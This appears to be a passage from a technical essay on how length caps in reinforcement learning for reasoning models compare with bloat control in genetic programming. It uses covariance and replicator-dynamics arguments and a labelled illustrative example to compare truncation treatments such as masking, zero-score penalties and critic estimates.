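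Khatri and colleagues compared forced endings with a penalty on long responses. They conclude that length penalties, like several other common techniques, mainly change how efficiently training uses computing power and have little effect on the performance it eventually reaches. When they raised the generation length from about 14K tokens to 32K, progress was slower at first but performance ended up higher, so forcing an answer at 12,288 tokens didn't fully make up for the lost reasoning. This suggests that the size of the cap matters more than the choice between forced endings and length penalties.

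They also associate low truncation with healthy training. Their largest model, a version of Llama 4 called Scout, had a low truncation rate and no signs of instability, and they list fewer truncations among the choices that seemed to help a model do well on new problems. But a rising truncation rate could be an early symptom of instability as well as a cause. With forced endings, a response should hit the final limit only if the model also overruns the 2,048 tokens for its solution, and a model that does this often may already be breaking down.

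## One calculation applied to both kinds of cap

The average size of the candidates in a search grows when size and score have a positive covariance, meaning that larger candidates tend to score better, and shrinks when the covariance is negative. For programs, this follows from the equation for average size in the first section, and for model responses it follows if training is somewhat idealised. A cap matters in both cases because it changes the scores of the largest candidates.

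### Average program size

Poli and colleagues also write the equation in terms of the expected change from one generation to the next:

E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ · (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t)).

Here Φ(ℓ, t) is the share of programs with size ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is again the probability of selecting a program of that size. The equation holds for symmetric crossover, where the chance of picking particular crossover points doesn't depend on the order in which the system drew the two parents.

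Suppose that selection is fitness-proportionate, so a program with twice the fitness is twice as likely to become a parent. Then p(ℓ, t) is Φ(ℓ, t) multiplied by the average fitness of programs of size ℓ and divided by the average fitness of the whole population. Substituting this into the equation gives

expected change in average size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness.

The covariance is the mean of size times fitness, minus the product of mean size and mean fitness. It is positive if larger programs tend to be fitter. Under tournament selection, the same formula works if each program's fitness is replaced with the expected number of times it is selected.

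Biologists know this formula as part of Price's theorem (1970). The theorem's second term, for systematic differences between parents and offspring, averages to zero under symmetric crossover. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem*, applied the theorem to a task with a depth limit. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, rewrote the size equation to show its connection with the theorem, then used it to control program size.

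Their method sets the constant c in parsimony pressure, which subtracts c·ℓ(x) from the fitness of a program x. The subtraction changes the covariance from Cov(ℓ, f) to Cov(ℓ, f) − c·Var(ℓ). This is zero if

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ),

so recalculating c in every generation should keep the average size constant. In runs of 500 generations on the six-input multiplexer, the average drifted a little but there was no runaway bloat. Variants of the method made the average follow a chosen course, such as a wave between 100 and 200 nodes. One variant left size alone until the average reached 250 and then held it there, which amounts to a cap on the average with no limit on any single program.

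### Average response length

The corresponding result for language models needs a stronger idealisation. Suppose that each possible response to a prompt has its own parameter, so training can make one response more likely without favouring similar ones. Suppose also that training follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. A response with probability w and expected reward r then changes at the rate

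dw/dt = w · (r − R̄),

where R̄ is the average reward over all responses. This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theory uses to describe how the shares of competing types change. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive it for a model that chooses among several fixed policies, and treating each policy as a single response gives the case here. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already linked the equation to natural policy gradients, and *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same form in the continuous-time limit of a PPO update.

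Multiplying each rate by the length of the response and adding up gives

rate of change in average length = Σ length · w · (r − R̄) = Cov(length, reward).

The formula for programs differs only in dividing by mean fitness, which matters when success is rare. If every score is 0 or 1 and a share p of the candidates succeeds, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average length between successes and failures. The table shows the factor that multiplies this difference in length. GRPO's factor is in between because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

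| Share of successes | Genetic programming | Idealised policy with GRPO's division | Idealised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The columns have different units because training speed also depends on the learning rate, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. Fitness-proportionate selection changes program size at full strength even when only one program in a hundred works, but without normalisation, the pressure on response length almost disappears at that success rate.

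Language-model researchers have independently derived parts of this result. *IAPO* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten reasoning, proves that a small update increases the average response length if length covaries positively with the total change in the log-probability of a response's tokens. This result is more general than the formula above because it doesn't require each response to have its own parameter. The formula is the special case in which the total change equals the response's reward minus the average reward.

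*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes length changes caused by the reward from those caused by a length bias in the loss. In its example, the responses of a model that handles images and text grew longer when it was trained on two datasets together, but became much shorter when it was trained on only one of them. The sign of the covariance can therefore depend on the choice of problems as well as on the cap.

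None of these papers mentions bloat in the parts that discuss length, and a search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no published comparison of bloat with response length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) calls the growth of responses "length inflation" and reviews explanations for it, such as reward models that implicitly score long answers higher. Its review covers work on reinforcement learning and doesn't mention genetic programming.

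### A worked example

Take a model with four kinds of response to a problem. These are made-up numbers, not results from an experiment.

| Length in thousands of tokens | Probability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Without a cap, the average length is 9.2, the average reward is 0.56, and the average of length times reward is 5.92. The covariance is 5.92 − 9.2 × 0.56 = +0.768, so responses get longer.

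A cap of 16,000 tokens cuts off the longest kind of response, but its full 20,000 tokens still count towards the average. The next table shows the rates of change at the start of training under different treatments, with the two lengths in thousands of tokens.

| Treatment of the longest responses | Average length of all responses | Average length of the other three kinds | Share of the longest responses |
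|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | +0.768 | +0.488 | +0.028 |
| Zero-score rule | −0.744 | +0.488 | −0.084 |
| Masked, but counted in the group mean | +0.163 | +0.488 | −0.017 |
| Masked, and left out of the mean | +0.390 | +0.488 | 0 |

With the same model, problem and cap, the average response gets shorter under the zero-score rule and longer under either form of masking. But the average finished response gets longer at the same rate in every row, because the treatment of the longest responses doesn't affect how the 2,000-, 6,000- and 10,000-token responses change in frequency relative to each other. The zero-score rule lowers the overall average only because it makes the longest responses rarer.

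When masked responses still count in the mean, some of the pressure to finish remains. In the example, one response in five is truncated, and the share of truncated responses falls a fifth as fast as it does under the zero-score rule. In this calculation, the fraction of the pressure that remains always equals the fraction of responses that are truncated, so masking keeps half of the pressure when half the responses are truncated and a fiftieth when 2% are. This form of masking can therefore slow a surge in truncation but does little to remove the last few truncated responses.

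The same numbers apply to programs of 20, 60, 100 and 200 nodes, with these values as their fitness. The initial average size is 92 nodes. Without a limit, the expected average in the next generation is 106. With a size limit of 160 and zero fitness for programs that exceed it, the expected average is 74. This is still above the initial average of 65 for programs within the limit, because the larger programs in that group are fitter.

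### What happens later in training

The covariance gives only the initial direction of change in average length, which can later reverse. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes a discrete version of natural policy gradient in which each step multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, repeated steps under the zero-score rule first reduce the average from 9,200 tokens to about 8,400. By then truncated responses are rare, and the average rises towards 10,000 as the best finished responses gain probability.

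A training log would show nearly the same curve. It records each truncated response as 16,000 tokens, so the average length would start at 8,400, dip to about 8,100 and then rise. Some of Yang and colleagues' runs had this shape, though other causes could also produce it.

Without a cap, the 10,000- and 20,000-token responses are equally good. Natural gradient keeps them at their original ratio of three to two, so the average length approaches 14,000 tokens. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among equally good options, ordinary gradient ascent increases the advantage of whichever was more common at the start. Here it would favour the 10,000-token responses, although they are no more accurate than the 20,000-token ones. At the start of training, though, all four covariances in the example have the same sign under ordinary gradient ascent.

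### When the system returns a parent

The formula for programs assumes that crossover does not change average size. Returning a parent in place of an oversized child breaks this assumption, because the parent is smaller. In the earlier example with strings, two parents of length 90 have offspring that average 90 without the limit but about 76 with it. If all strings are equally fit, the covariance is zero, so the formula wrongly predicts no change in average size.

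Redrawing causes this problem because legal children are smaller on average than children overall. The zero-score rule doesn't, because it leaves oversized programs in the population and changes only their fitness.

### Shared parameters

A test of masking under an 8K cap by He and colleagues gives a rough check of the calculation for responses. The three treatments ranked in the same order by their effect on truncation as they did in the example. But when masked responses didn't count in the mean, truncation rose steadily in the experiment, whereas the example predicts that it stays constant.

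The likely reason is that a real model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response. If training favours 10,000-token solutions over 2,000-token ones, it probably reinforces habits such as checking each step, which make 20,000-token responses more common too. A masked response, whose probability stays unchanged in the idealised calculation, can therefore become more likely in a real model because it resembles the responses that training rewards.

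Parameters are also shared across prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with Gemma 3 1B, a small model they had taught to play two roles. As "Alice" it answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. At first it chose each role about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, it chose Alice almost every time, so its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on the same questions labelled B.

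Training never used the B questions, so a covariance calculated separately for each prompt would predict no change on them. The experiment was deliberately artificial, and response length may not behave like a choice between two roles. But if a model has a brief style and a thorough one, a cap that penalises the thorough style on some problems could make it rarer on all problems.

### Normalisation and clipping

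For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation only changes the speed of training. With several prompts, it also changes how much each one counts, which can reverse the overall direction.

Suppose that half the responses to one prompt are correct, and the correct ones are 2,000 tokens longer than the wrong ones. The covariance, in thousands of tokens, is 0.25 × 2 = +0.5. On an easier prompt, 95% are correct, and the correct ones are 6,000 tokens shorter, so the covariance is 0.0475 × (−6) = −0.285. The two sum to +0.215, so the average length goes up. GRPO divides the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.218, which gives +1.00 and −1.31, so the average length goes down instead.

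With group normalisation, a length penalty on some responses also shifts the advantages of the others, as DAPO's soft penalty did. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) points out that this can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. A shift that applies equally to all responses has no effect in the idealised calculation, but in a real model an advantage's sign can matter, as it may have in the garbled endings that MiniMax saw.

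Clipping weakens the link between reward and change in probability. *DAPO* explains that, with the usual bound of 1.2, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, however large the token's advantage. A token with a probability of 0.9 has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Unlikely tokens that would start a longer line of reasoning can therefore gain less than the covariance implies.

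### Dividing the loss by length

Because plain GRPO weights every response equally, a token in a 16,000-token response has an eighth of the weight of a token in a 2,000-token response. The best-known criticism of this weighting is in the 2025 paper on Dr. GRPO, a modified version of the algorithm. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, quotes the Dr. GRPO paper's finding that GRPO "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)".

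In the worked example, this effect is large enough to reverse the change in average length. If each advantage is divided by the number of tokens the model generated, the rate of change under the zero-score rule goes from −0.744 to +0.024, even though the rewards are the same. The truncation rate still falls, but short wrong answers now receive by far the largest penalty per response, so they disappear faster and the average length rises slightly.

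*DAPO* reports a similar problem in practice. Averaging the loss within each response failed to penalise long, low-quality text effectively and led to what the paper calls an unhealthy increase in entropy and length. DAPO's token-level loss makes the push on a whole response proportional to that response's advantage again, as the covariance calculation assumes.

A model can still improve when its updates are weighted by length. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) proves that the update raises the expected reward if all correct responses share one weight and all wrong responses share another, even if the two weights differ. Harm can come only from differences in weight within either group, and in the worked example the average reward rises despite such differences.

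*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a related point about a different loss, for which dividing by length leaves the ideal policy unchanged. But an error of a given size counts ten times as much on a 100-token response as on a 1,000-token one, so a model that can't match the ideal policy exactly would presumably make larger errors on its long responses.

### The unknown length of truncated responses

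The worked example assumes that truncated responses would have stopped at 20,000 tokens. If they count as 16,000 tokens instead, as they do in a training log, the rate of change is −0.408 under the zero-score rule and +0.230 when masked responses still count in the mean. Each rate has the same sign as under the 20,000-token assumption but a quite different size.

With masking, the average length falls instead of rising if the truncated responses would have averaged more than about 30,000 tokens, because even a slight drop in their number then outweighs the growth of finished responses. The zero-score rule lowers the average however far past the cap the truncated responses would have run.

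### Estimating the value of an unfinished response

Reinforcement learning offers another way to treat a truncated response, which is to estimate how it would have turned out. In PPO, the critic can supply this estimate. As *DAPO* sets out, PPO builds each advantage from terms of the form

δ = R + γ·V(next) − V(current),

where R is the reward for a step, V is the critic's prediction before or after it, and γ is a discount that reduces the weight of later rewards. When a response ends by itself, nothing follows, so V(next) is 0. If the trainer treats a truncated response as finished, V(next) is 0 there too, which amounts to the zero-score rule. The alternative is to keep the critic's prediction at the point where the cap cut the text off.

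*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) argued for this before anyone trained reasoning models in this way, and it distinguished two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the episode really ends there, and the agent should know how much time is left. If the limit exists only to make training practical, the learner should use the estimated value of continuing. Much of the dispute over masking comes from the same distinction.

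In the worked example, an estimate of v for the truncated responses changes the covariance to

−0.744 + 2.16·v.

The true chance of success is 0.7, and if a critic predicts it exactly, the result is +0.768, the same as without a cap. Any estimate above about 0.34 makes the average length rise. An accurate critic would also assign a value near 0 to a looping response and near 1 to a nearly complete solution.

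The critic has little to learn from at the cap. In many control tasks, a robot can reach the same position early in one episode and at the time limit in another, so the training data includes what happens next. A language model's critic takes the whole response so far as its input, so a text of 16,000 tokens occurs only at the cap, and the training data never includes its continuation. The critic has to extrapolate from shorter text. If it was trained with truncated responses counted as zero, it will predict a value near zero for text close to the cap, and using that prediction will change very little.

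Loops are a particular risk because the critic can overvalue them without any measurable error. While a model repeats itself, R is 0 at every step. If γ is 1, as it can be when only the final answer matters, a critic that gives the loop a constant value of 0.5 has no error to correct, since V(next) always equals V(current). The mistake could persist indefinitely, leaving the loop unpenalized. One remedy would be to let a small random share of truncated responses run well past the cap, so that the critic is occasionally trained on their endings.

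GRPO can't use this method directly because it has no critic. Zhou and colleagues' PPO runs had one, but none of the three treatments they compared kept the critic's estimate at the cut. Khatri and colleagues' forced endings are a rough substitute, since they measure how often the reasoning so far leads to a correct answer. But they measure the value of stopping at the cap, not of continuing past it, so they tend to undervalue a response that needed more time.

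Genetic programming has no use for such an estimate, because the system can run an oversized program and measure its fitness directly.
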